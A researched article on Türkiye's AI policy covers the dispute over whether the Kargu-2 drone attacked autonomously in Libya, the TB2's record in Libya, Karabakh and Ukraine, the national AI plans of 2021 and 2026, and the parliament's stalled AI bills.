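# Türkiye's AI strategy, AI bills and drone exports

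## Background, and Turkish drones in three wars, 2019–2022

Türkiye, a NATO member of about 85 million people, has written two national plans for artificial intelligence since 2021, and its parliament has debated several AI bills. Over the same years, the country has become a large exporter of armed drones.

Under constitutional changes that took full effect in 2018, the president heads the executive and appoints ministers. The Defence Industry Agency (SSB), which runs arms procurement and development, answers to the president. The parliament, the Grand National Assembly of Türkiye (TBMM), passes the budget and statutes. Statutes bind everyone and can create offences and fines. The president can issue a presidential circular to instruct state bodies or put a national plan into effect without a vote in the TBMM, but a circular cannot place new duties on companies or citizens.

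An important distinction among military drones is whether a person chooses the target. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose weapons a human operator releases, even if it can take off, fly and land by itself. A loitering munition is a small drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits its target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used much the same definition in a 2021 statement, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints for law students. The categories overlap, since a loitering munition is also an autonomous weapon if no person chooses what it hits.

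### The Kargu-2 and how it finds a target

STM, a state-owned Turkish arms company, builds the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition that one soldier can operate. According to STM's product page, *KARGU*, the current version weighs 7.7 kilograms with its payload, flies for about half an hour and works up to 10 kilometres from its operator. It carries an anti-personnel or an armour-piercing charge. If the operator calls off an attack, the drone returns and can be reused.

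Software can do some of the jobs involved in finding a target without doing all of them. The drone can fly itself to an area, where its daylight and infrared cameras film the ground and image-recognition software sorts what they pick up into classes such as person or vehicle. Once a soldier or the software has marked one of these objects as the target, tracking software keeps it in view and guides the final dive. The dispute over the Kargu-2 is about whether the software chooses the target, which would make it an autonomous weapon, or a soldier chooses it from the video, which would make it a guided munition.

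STM now states that the operator performs the entire strike, but in 2021 it advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to moving or stationary targets, including people. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) described an autonomous mode in which a user could program the drone to attack without a data link to the ground.

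### Two sentences in a UN report

In April 2019 forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Türkiye armed the government. The United Arab Emirates supplied Haftar, and Russian private military companies fought on his side. Libya was under a UN arms embargo throughout, and a UN panel of experts reported to the Security Council on who was breaking it. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021, S/2021/229) runs to 548 pages, very little of which concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone.

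The panel's table of transfers to the government side lists the Kargu-2, which the panel identified on 27 May 2020, as an embargo violation and names Türkiye as the state responsible. In a note to the table, the panel explains that it holds the country of manufacture responsible only if that country appears in the column for responsible states. The entry therefore attributes the violation to Türkiye, beyond identifying the drone as Turkish-made.

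The claim that was reported around the world comes from paragraph 63, where the panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions had hunted down supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

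Because of the "or", the first statement would be true whether remotely piloted aircraft did nearly all of the hunting or the Kargu-2 did a good part of it. The second describes only how the munitions had been set up. A weapon that can work without a data link may still have one, with a soldier at the other end watching the video and giving the order.

There is no date for any Kargu-2 strike either. Press accounts put the attack in March 2020, but Libya's prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March, and the panel placed the pursuit of the convoys at an unspecified later date. Haftar's forces were still leaving the Tripoli area in early June.

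The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph of its report, but in context the phrase refers to the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made, truck-mounted air defence system that Haftar's side was losing in numbers. James Vincent, in an otherwise careful article for The Verge that Rešlová reprints, took it to mean Haftar's forces as a whole. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) went further and said the UN had found that the Kargu-2 contributed to the casualties.

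For the Kargu-2, the panel refers readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic. The panel says elsewhere that these infographics provide the evidence for the major embargo violations, and its table of transfers cites annex 30 for that purpose. The annex therefore bears on whether Türkiye sent the weapon to Libya. A photograph of a drone or its wreckage could not show which mode the weapon's users chose there. Establishing that would require the software settings from a recovered munition, a record of radio traffic, or testimony from the crew.

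The panel may have had such evidence. It said that it relied on corroborated evidence, and for its account of the campaign it listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, its own work and social media commentary. But the sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, so a reader cannot tell which of these sources, if any, supports it.

### Did it choose its own targets?

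The story broke in late May 2021, more than two months after the report came out. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating flatly that a drone able to pick its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, before adding "if confirmed". Much of the coverage followed an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and terrorism. Kallenborn was more guarded than the headlines, writing that the episode would be a historic first *if* an autonomous attack had killed anyone, as quoted in WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021).

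STM denied this. According to the EurAsian Times, the company's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel at any moment before impact. By his account, the drone uses autonomy to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor anonymously that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, and that the drones flew themselves to the target area, where operators on the ground then decided on each strike.

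These denials deserve some weight because they come from people in a position to know and agree in detail. But those people represent the manufacturer and the armed forces of a state that the UN had just accused of breaking an embargo. STM's description of its product has also varied with the occasion. In 2026 it quoted the same Güleryüz celebrating the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by twenty Kargus at a Turkish exercise. That is evidence of the company's ambitions, but it doesn't establish what the software could do in 2020.

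Kallenborn thought the UN report heavily implied that machine learning had picked the targets, but told George Mason University, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Jack McDonald, who lectures in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but pointed out that long-range rockets and howitzers had also hit Haftar's columns in the same fighting, so attributing any death to one small drone would be hard even with better records.

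It is also unclear what the drone could do. In *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depended on how much of the strike its software could carry out. Most definitions would cover a drone that could perform every step and tell many kinds of target apart, but one that only locked on to a moving shape and followed it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR found too little technical detail in the UN report to settle the question, and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. It also doubted the sales brochures, which it considered about as credible as the denials.

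The claim that the Kargu-2 attack was the first of its kind is also open to question. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours, listens for the radar of an air defence battery and dives on it without human approval. The panel's table records a Harpy in Libya, identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2 entry, with no state named as responsible. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations asked at the time why the Kargu-2 was getting so much attention when loitering munitions had been in combat for a while. The best answer is that a Harpy homes on a radar signal, which a passer-by does not give off, whereas a camera and a classifier can mistake a civilian for a soldier. At most, then, Libya saw the first attack on people by a weapon that identifies them by camera. The public evidence establishes that the Kargu-2 was there and makes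 it plausible that it could attack autonomously, but does not establish that it did, so the claim of a first remains unproven.

It may never be possible to establish this with more certainty. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control. Kallenborn (2025) has since argued in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* for checking afterwards whether a drone was operating autonomously, using methods from the forensic examination of captured drones.

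### What the lawyers made of it

Some lawyers thought the press was wrong to focus on whether a human approved each strike. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at Exeter, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that legality depends on how and where commanders use the weapon. The law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. Image recognition might be able to do so when troops wear uniforms, but would struggle in a civil war where many fighters wear ordinary clothes. A commander could avoid most of this difficulty by sending the drone only where civilians are unlikely to be.

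The case the panel described is harder. Soldiers in retreat are still lawful targets, but not if they are wounded or trying to surrender. A camera may be able to detect a man throwing down his rifle, but it will not easily detect that a man is unconscious or too badly hurt to drop his weapon. Nasu concludes that a commander who uses such a system knowing that it cannot spare these people may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which is a crime whether a person or a machine fires. Because the commander remains responsible throughout, Nasu sees no gap in accountability and little use in a treaty banning the whole class of weapons.

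The ICRC disagrees about the treaty. In its 2021 statement, it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest by place, duration and type of target. That rule would prohibit using a Kargu-2 that worked as the panel described against troops, even on a battlefield without civilians, where Nasu would allow it. The ICRC made its case in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which Türkiye and other states discuss such weapons.

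### The Bayraktar TB2

The Bayraktar TB2, the aircraft that established Türkiye's reputation as a drone power, is remotely piloted. It can take off, cruise and land by itself, but a crew in a ground station watches the video, marks the target with a laser and releases the bomb. Baykar, a private company, builds the TB2, which has been in Turkish service since 2014. It is cheap for an armed aircraft and can stay in the air for a day, but it cruises at only about 130 kilometres an hour and has little defence against missiles.

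At the end of 2019, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, the Libyan government's TB2s could make only local strikes. Haftar's forces could hit them on the ground at the Tripoli and Misrata airports, and easily shot them down with Pantsir S-1 batteries supplied by the Emirates. Haftar also had Chinese-made Wing Loong II armed drones and controlled the sky over most of the country.

In early 2020, the changes were mostly in the support around the TB2. After signing a military agreement with the Tripoli government in November 2019, Türkiye sent frigates with air defence missiles to the coast, Hawk missile batteries to guard the two airports, and Korkut anti-aircraft guns that moved with the troops. The Koral jamming system blocked Haftar's drones. Turkish military advisers advised the government's forces, and their planning improved. With this protection, the TB2 could search for targets,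 and Turkish-made howitzers and rocket launchers fired on Haftar's older tanks and guns. Drones and loitering munitions then wore down the Pantsirs until Haftar's units had no real protection from air attack.

The panel credited the combination with turning the war in western Libya. Its account of the campaign does not say how many TB2s were lost or how many targets they destroyed, and separate figures for the TB2 would mean little because artillery, jamming and several kinds of drone were used together. The advantage did not last. In May 2020 MiG-29 and Su-24 jets arrived on Haftar's side, Russian contractors operated more Pantsirs, and the front settled into another stand-off.

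Azerbaijan had better conditions in the autumn of 2020, when it fought Armenia for six weeks over Nagorno-Karabakh. Many of the Armenian air defence systems were Soviet designs from the 1970s and 1980s, poorly suited to detecting small, high-flying aircraft. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes as decoys to make the batteries reveal their positions, then struck them with TB2s and Israeli loitering munitions. With the batteries gone, the TB2s could freely attack tanks, guns and trucks, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry published videos of the strikes almost daily.

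By November 2020, the Dutch researcher Stijn Mitzer had recorded the loss of 185 Armenian T-72 tanks, 182 artillery pieces and 26 surface-to-air missile systems on his website Oryx, which counts only equipment losses visible in photographs or film. Oryx listed two Azerbaijani TB2s as lost. The Armenian figures cover every cause of loss, so they are only an upper limit on the TB2's recorded kills. The method also favours drones, because a TB2 films its successes, while a tank that an infantryman hits at night may leave no picture. Still, two aircraft is a very small loss for a campaign on that scale. In April 2021, Canada stopped sales of drone technology to Türkiye because Azerbaijan had used Canadian equipment in the war, the EurAsian Times reported.

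Ukraine had bought TB2s before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and at first the war seemed to repeat the pattern. Russian columns drove towards Kyiv with badly coordinated air defences, and in the first weeks Ukrainian crews released footage of strikes on supply vehicles and on missile launchers that should have been able to shoot the drones down. In May, TB2s hit Russian patrol boats and air defence systems around Snake Island in the Black Sea, a few weeks after Russia had lost the cruiser *Moskva*, which had helped protect the area.

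By the summer the front had hardened, and Russia had placed overlapping layers of long-range missiles, short-range batteries and jammers behind it. A large, slow aircraft that depends on a radio link could not survive there for long. By the end of 2022, Oryx had confirmed the loss of more than a dozen Ukrainian TB2s, a minimum figure because it excludes wrecks that nobody photographed. New strike videos became rare. Ukraine had no equivalent of the frigates, missile batteries and jammers that Türkiye had used to clear the way for its drones in Libya, and Ukrainian crews increasingly used the TB2 for reconnaissance from a distance, leaving strikes to other weapons.

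## Two national AI plans and the bodies that run them, 2021–2026

Türkiye's first national AI plan took effect five months after the UN panel reported on the Kargu-2. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) through Circular 2021/18. Resmî Gazete, the official gazette, published it on 20 August 2021 as *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi (2021-2025)*.

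The Digital Transformation Office, a unit of the presidency that handled e-government, drafted the strategy with the Ministry of Industry and Technology. According to the OECD's database entry *National AI Strategy* (2025), the vice president was responsible for carrying it out, and the budget was €12.5 million a year. The drafters set six priorities: training experts, supporting research and start-ups, opening up data and computing, adapting regulation, cooperating with other countries, and preparing industry and workers for change. *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a summary by SETA, a think tank close to the government, counts 24 objectives and 119 measures under these priorities.

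### Targets and results

Turkish Minute, a news site critical of the government, lists the main targets for the end of 2025. AI was to contribute 5 percent of GDP, and 50,000 people were to work in the field. Central and local government were to have 1,000 AI specialists, and universities were to produce 10,000 graduates with advanced degrees in AI. Türkiye was to rank among the top 20 countries in international AI indexes.

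Only the ranking has a public result. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, placed Türkiye 53rd of 195 countries in its 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, with 58.91 points out of 100. The index measures how well prepared governments are to use AI, so it is a poor guide to the strength of a country's laboratories or companies, but 53rd is still well short of 20th. Oxford Insights credited Türkiye with strong digital foundations but noted that commitments from several years earlier remained unfulfilled.

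The government has published no result for the other four targets. The GDP target would have been hard to measure anyway. Türkiye's economy produced about $1.3 trillion in 2024, so 5 percent would have been about $65 billion, but whether AI contributed that much would depend on what was counted. If a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, a statistician could count all of its lending income, a small part of it or none. The jobs target has the same problem. When an OECD analyst updated the *National AI Strategy* entry on 25 December 2025, a week before the strategy expired, the strategy was still listed as unevaluated.

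The industry ministry's own review, printed at the back of the next plan, mostly lists activities. Schools now teach AI, the state has supported more than 100 AI projects in three years, and the national research computing network has grown. These outputs do not show how close Türkiye came to any of the numerical targets it set in 2021.

The Turkish government's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan* kept the six priorities and divided them into numbered actions, each with a responsible institution and a list of others that were to help. Action 1.1, for example, made the industry ministry responsible for attracting foreign AI talent. These assignments made it easier to see who had failed if an action wasn't carried out, but the plan didn't always define success. In the Turkish text, *Ulusal Yapay Zeka Stratejisi 2024 2025*, the government promised AI training for public employees (Action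 1.8) but didn't say how many it would train. It also promised national occupational standards for AI work (Action 1.9).

### Who runs AI policy now

Erdoğan abolished the Digital Transformation Office, which had helped write the strategy, in March 2025, with nine months of the action plan left. In December 2025 he divided AI policy between two new directorates. The Directorate General of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence, part of the industry ministry, is responsible for companies, research and the national plan. The Directorate General of Public Artificial Intelligence, part of the Cybersecurity Presidency, is responsible for the state's own use of AI. The Cybersecurity Presidency is an agency under the president, created in January 2025.

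The new plan divides the work fairly clearly. The ministry's directorate acts as secretariat to a new National Artificial Intelligence Board and houses the programme office that tracks progress. The Cybersecurity Presidency leads the introduction of AI in government. Every ministry is to look for possible uses, run pilots and expand the ones that work, and at least 10 ministries are to start a total of at least 30 pilots within 12 months. The two bodies share responsibility for several other actions, including the one on regulation.

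The president chairs the board, a step up from the vice president's role in 2021. It approves yearly implementation plans, settles disputes over which body is in charge, steers large investments and publishes an annual policy letter. In late August 2026, however, TRT Haber's *Ulusal Yapay Zeka Kurulu oluşturuluyor* still described the board as yet to be set up. A board of ministers under the president can resolve disputes that a directorate cannot, but it depends on how much time the president gives it.

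### The 2026–2030 action plan

Erdoğan announced the plan on 13 June 2026 at a summit in Istanbul. It took effect through Circular 2026/9, which the official gazette published on 18 August. The circular requires public institutions covered by the plan to carry out their duties under it, and requires other public bodies to assist (Polat, 2026, *Presidential Circular on Türkiye's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan (2026–2030)*).

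The Ministry of Industry and Technology's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* ("Türkiye AI Action Plan") groups 16 actions under four axes. "Recognise" covers public awareness, skills, data and rules. "Benefit" covers computing and the use of AI in government and industry. "Produce" covers funding, models and robotics, and "govern" covers foreign investment, diplomacy and safety testing. The ministry plans to set up institutions and pilots in 2026 and 2027 and start expanding what works in 2028.

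Several targets resemble those of 2021. The new plan calls for 10,000 advanced AI specialists, the same number as the old target for graduates, but no longer requires them to have an advanced degree. Third- and fourth-year engineering students and young working engineers will train as specialists in a modular, project-based programme. A further 100,000 professionals in fields such as law, health and farming are to learn to apply AI in their work. The ministry wants both groups trained by the end of 2027, and at least 70 percent of the specialists to go on to AI jobs or product development. It also wants 5 million citizens to complete a basic AI literacy course within two years.

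The plan sets aside 10 billion lira for a research fund and 15 billion for a growth fund, and aims to give AI at least 2 percent of the public investment programme. Only the yearly implementation plans will give the cost of each action, and parliament must still pass the budget.

The ministry has made progress easier to check this time. A public website is to show each action's responsible body, timetable, spending and status, with the status marked green, yellow or red. The first progress report is due within 12 months of the plan's publication, and each report must include some independent assessment by academics or an international organisation. The plan's earliest deadlines, at six months, had not yet passed in early December 2026, so it is too soon to say whether the ministry is keeping to the plan.

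### How much computing the plan would buy

According to the plan's summary, a programme called "GPU for All" will give researchers, start-ups and small companies 10 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of processor that developers use to train and run most AI models. The promised total equals about 1,140 GPUs running without pause for a year (10,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours). If the GPUs stood idle a third of the time, the programme would need about 1,700.

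The detailed text of Action 6 instead gives a target of at least 2 million GPU-hours a year in the first phase, rising to at least 20 million by the end of 2028. That is equivalent to roughly 230 processors running all year, rising to 2,280. The 10 million figure may be a midpoint, but the ministry does not explain it. For comparison, Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. The Turkish programme could support many university projects and small or medium-sized models, but it is far too small to train a national frontier model.

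The programme is also tiny compared with the plan's best-known target, at least 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity by 2030. A modern AI processor draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so even 2,280 of them would use about 3.4 megawatts, or a third of 1 percent of a gigawatt. Nearly all of the planned capacity would therefore serve commercial customers or the state.

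The ministry expects at least $10 billion of investment, mostly private, to pay for the gigawatt of data centre capacity. Industry estimates in 2025 commonly priced a new gigawatt site filled with AI chips at $35 billion or more, so $10 billion would be enough only if much of the gigawatt consists of ordinary data centres, which cost far less. The target's wording allows this. Moroğlu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*, a law firm's summary, describes the target as the total installed capacity of the country's data centres, which would include existing ones. Türkiye could therefore reach it with only a modest amount of computing for AI.

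Electricity is a further constraint. Data centre contracts must specify at least 60 percent low-carbon power, which includes nuclear, and the ministry wants long-term agreements for at least 10 terawatt-hours of such power a year. That is more than the 8.8 terawatt-hours a gigawatt of continuous demand would use in a year, unless the gigawatt figure covers only computing equipment and excludes cooling.

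### Testing high-impact systems before use

Actions 4 and 16 contain the plan's main safety measures. Action 4 proposes a framework that takes account of the EU's approach, in which duties increase with risk. Developers of low-risk systems would complete a simple checklist, and developers of medium-risk systems would write a short algorithmic impact assessment, an analysis of how the system might affect people. A high-impact system would need a longer assessment, a model card (a public summary of its purpose and known limits), and a detailed technical file for regulators.

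The ministry defines high-impact systems by where people use them. Its list includes health, education, employment, social assistance, credit scoring, biometric identification, policing, the courts and anything that directly affects children or vulnerable groups, but it does not include military systems.

Under Action 16, technicians would test high-impact systems before they go live and at each major update. The tests would cover security, performance, robustness, bias, explainability, data protection and resistance to cyberattack. The Artificial Intelligence Institute of TÜBİTAK, the state's scientific research council, would develop the methods and tools, and the Cybersecurity Presidency would coordinate the work.

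Neither body is independent of what it would test. TÜBİTAK builds language models, and the Cybersecurity Presidency is in charge of spreading AI through the government, with targets for how many pilots to start. Honest testing is still possible, and few other Turkish institutions have the expertise. But an official may have to report a failed test to the same agency that wanted the system in use.

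Whether the plan is binding depends on who runs the AI system. The circular makes it an instruction to government bodies. The ministry wants every new high-impact public system to have an impact assessment and a model card within the first 12 months, and under Action 7 such systems should also have gone through certification and evaluation. An official who ignored this would be disobeying the president, but actions 4, 7 and 16 set no penalty and don't explicitly empower anyone to stop a system that fails.

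None of this is yet a legal duty for private companies. The Turkish text of Action 4 says only that impact assessments and model cards will be made standard, though Moroğlu Arseven writes that they "will be mandatory" for high-impact systems. According to the plan's glossary, its definitions explain policy, and later legislation will define any concept that needs legal force. Under Action 16, a short general statute would leave the details to secondary regulations. A bank or hospital group could therefore decline the tests today without violating the plan, though it would still have to obey existing laws such as Law 6698, the data protection statute.

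A separate ethics board, with members from government, business, universities and civil society, would publish guidance and pass complaints to the right institution, but inspections and sanctions would stay with the regulators of each sector. Action 16's targets include a roadmap towards safety guides and standards, but no number of systems to test. The targets are more specific for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision for a limited time. The ministry wants sandboxes in at least five sectors, and wants a quarter of the projects that complete them to be licensed or bought by the state within a year.

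### Research and Turkish-language models

TÜBİTAK is the centre of public AI research. It funds work by companies and universities and develops technology in its own institutes, as its representatives told a TBMM commission on AI. Its network and computing centre, ULAKBİM, runs the national research computing service, TRUBA. Commission members visiting the centre saw ARF ACC, which their chair, Fatih Dönmez, described to the TBMM as Türkiye's most powerful supercomputer. Turkish researchers can also apply for time on European machines, because Türkiye takes part in EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The 2026 plan gives no current total for public GPU capacity, so there is no baseline for judging its targets.

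Erdoğan named several Turkish language models when he presented the plan, according to Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper. TÜBİTAK has developed one called Bilge. Havelsan, a state-controlled defence software company, has a model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Baykar, the maker of the TB2, is working on language models with the T3 Foundation, a technology charity. The inclusion of two defence companies reflects an aim Erdoğan stated at the summit, to apply Türkiye's defence industry experience to AI.

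A national model could be useful even if it is weaker than foreign ones, because a ministry can run it on its own servers, keep citizens' data in the country and go on using it if a foreign supplier withdraws. The claim that it would handle Turkish better is harder to assess, because the announcement included no benchmark scores for any of these models. *Cetvel* (2025), a benchmark of Turkish-language tasks, compared 33 open-weight models and found that those tuned for Turkish generally did worse than general-purpose models such as Llama 3. It predates Bilge, which may do better, but there is no good reason to assume so until TÜBİTAK publishes results on a shared test.

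The ministry also wants a joint model for the Turkic languages, starting with at least two other members of the Organization of Turkic States, an intergovernmental body that includes Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. The partners would use federated training, in which each country trains the model on its own data and shares the resulting changes to the model but not the data. A first version is due by the end of 2027. Working together makes sense for languages with relatively little text online, but the countries still have to agree on who owns the model and who may sell it.

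Foreign companies still have a role in this pursuit of digital sovereignty. Under the plan, international cloud services count as part of the national computing supply, and Microsoft's Turkish subsidiary said it had signed a cooperation protocol on AI skills with the industry ministry. At the same summit, Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, attacked the monopoly of global technology companies and called for open-source alternatives.

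### Civilian diplomacy

Türkiye has mostly joined the same international AI agreements as other middle-sized economies. It adopted the OECD's AI principles as a member in 2019, and the G20, which also includes Türkiye, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. In 2022 it joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international forum for research and policy that has since merged with the OECD's AI work. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. It also backed the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

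Türkiye gave up little by making these commitments, since none of them is legally binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, is a treaty that requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, at least in the public sector, with an exemption for national security. Türkiye has belonged to the Council of Europe since 1950, but by late 2025, more than a year after the convention opened for signature in Vilnius, it had not signed, although the EU, Britain and the United States had. Signing alone would not bind Türkiye, because it would also have to ratify the convention, which normally requires a law from the TBMM.

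## AI bills, data rules and blocked content, 2022–2026

The TBMM has passed no statute on AI. The closest thing to one is a criminal offence it created in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 217/A of the Penal Code, "publicly disseminating misleading information", carries one to three years in prison. A prosecutor must show that the information was false, that it concerned security, public order or public health, that it was liable to disturb the peace, and that the defendant spread it solely to cause anxiety, fear or panic. The "solely" requirement should make convictions rare, but within two months a court had jailed a local journalist, Sinan Aygül, pending trial over a report of child abuse. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court rejected the main opposition party's request to annul the article.

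### Fakes in the 2023 elections

The most influential fake of the May 2023 presidential election was made with ordinary video editing. At a rally in Istanbul, Erdoğan showed a video that combined a campaign film by his opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, with an unrelated recording of a commander of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), so that the commander seemed to clap along. The PKK is an armed group that Türkiye and the EU list as terrorist. Erdoğan later dismissed the question of whether the video was a montage and insisted that the PKK had supported Kılıçdaroğlu anyway.

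Muharrem İnce, a minor candidate, withdrew three days before the vote, after sexual images said to show him had spread online. He said they were fakes made by putting his face on pornographic footage. No public forensic analysis has established whether the images were fake or whether anyone used AI. Kılıçdaroğlu warned of deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a person) and accused Russia of spreading fabricated material, which the Kremlin denied. Fact-checkers attributed some lesser clips to AI, including one in which Kılıçdaroğlu appeared to speak fluent English.

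Article 217/A would have been poorly suited to the rally film, which apparently aimed to discredit a rival, not to cause panic. A rule requiring labels on AI-made content would not have covered the film, because it contained none.

### Five bills and no law

Members of the TBMM have introduced at least five AI bills since then. There is no record that any had become law by early December 2026.

| Submitted | What it would change | Main rule | Highest penalty |
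|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | New AI law | Risk assessments, and registration of high-risk systems | 35 million lira or 7% of turnover |
| July or November 2025 (no. 2/3358) | Penal Code and four other laws | Liability for users and developers, and a six-hour limit for blocking some AI content | Prison, or fines of up to 10 million lira |
| 5 December 2025 | Law 5651, the internet law | Labels on AI-generated content | Prison under article 217/A |
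| 9 January 2026 | Law 6698 | Platform liability for AI content shared without a person's consent | 5% of turnover for each item |
| 26 June 2026 (no. 2/3744) | New fund | Money for adapting to AI and automation | – |

The June 2024 bill is the only one that resembles the EU AI Act. The English text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (Turkish Parliament)* (2024), has eight short articles. High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the rules, but the bill doesn't define which systems are high-risk or name the authority that would register them. It sets its heaviest fine for "prohibited" applications but doesn't prohibit any.

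The drafters seem to have copied the EU's fines and changed the currency. The EU's top fine is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The bill's is 35 million lira, worth about €1 million in June 2024, or 7 percent of turnover. For a large company the percentage would matter far more, but the bill doesn't say which of the two limits applies.

Bill 2/3358 is more about what people do with AI than about product safety. Two law firms differ on when it was submitted. CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Law Is On The Agenda* (2025) gives 23 July 2025, while Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content* gives 7 November. The provisions match, so both probably describe the same bill. The sponsor appears to be Halil Öztürk of the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), Erdoğan's ally in parliament. *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025), an early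 September news item from the free-speech group Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim, describes a bill of his with the same main provisions.

This bill would punish users as perpetrators if they direct an AI system to commit a crime. It would raise the penalty by half for a developer whose design or training of the system made the crime possible. The clause on developers does not mention whether they meant any harm, at least in the lawyer Yalçın's (2025) translation in *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems In Türkiye*. Turkish criminal law normally requires intent, so a judge might read that requirement into the clause. Otherwise, almost any chatbot developer would be exposed to the higher penalty, because a model that can write a letter of complaint can also write a criminal insult.

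Deepfakes would have to carry an indelible label, with fines of 500,000 to 5 million lira for omitting it. Content that violates personal rights or endangers public security would have to be blocked within six hours, with content providers and AI developers jointly responsible. Service providers would have to make training data auditable, verify content, and take steps to reduce hallucinations (false model output presented as fact). The state could suspend a service for serious breaches that threaten public order.

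Yalçın found the bill's drafting vague enough to allow arbitrary use. The bill doesn't define "AI system developers" or "political manipulation", although the second would be a ground for immediate blocking. It may also cite the wrong article of the Penal Code. Yalçın and CBC Law both report that it would add the offence of threat to Law 5651's list of blockable crimes, citing Article 28, but that article excuses people who commit crimes under duress. The offence of threat is in Article 106.

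The next two bills are narrower. The December 2025 bill would require a visible sign, logo or notice on AI-generated content and tie unlabelled content to article 217/A, according to the law firm CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability*. The January 2026 bill would instead penalise the platform. The fine of 5 percent of the previous year's turnover would apply separately to each item, so twenty items would cost a company a full year's turnover. That risk would give platforms good reason to screen posts before publication and delete doubtful ones, including satire. The preamble states that the amendment does not restrict freedom of expression.

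The latest bill would create an Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Social Transformation Adaptation Fund. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Law on Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Social Transformation Adaptation* (2026), lists the bill under taxation, which suggests that businesses would pay for the fund.

### Why the bills stall

Since 2018, only members of parliament have been able to introduce bills other than the budget, so ruling-party members introduce the government's bills. The speaker refers each bill to a committee, where parties hold seats in proportion to their numbers in parliament. The majority decides which bills the committee takes up and can leave a bill there without considering it. In *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye*, CMS gives this as the main reason for slow progress on the June 2024 bill, whose sponsoring party holds few seats.

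A government-backed bill moves much faster. On 27 November 2025, two ruling-party members, one of them the Justice Committee's deputy chair, and 50 colleagues submitted bill 2/3393, which had nearly the same title as bill 2/3358. The committee met to discuss it six days later, according to TBMM records, and parliament passed it before the end of the year. Digital Policy Alert's separate entry for the AI bill, *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* (2025), still lists that bill as under deliberation. Öztürk belongs to an allied party and sits on the Justice Committee, so party size can't be the whole explanation. A bill also needs the support of the ruling party's leadership, and the government has made its own promise of a legal framework in the 2026–2030 action plan.

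### The parliamentary commission

The TBMM has paid more attention to AI as a subject of research. In October 2024 it voted to set up a 22-member AI commission with a three-month mandate, according to Moroğlu Arseven. The members elected Fatih Dönmez, a former energy minister from the ruling Justice and Development Party (AKP), as chair on 14 January 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *Parliament's AI commission holds inaugural meeting*. The commission held its first working meeting on 28 January.

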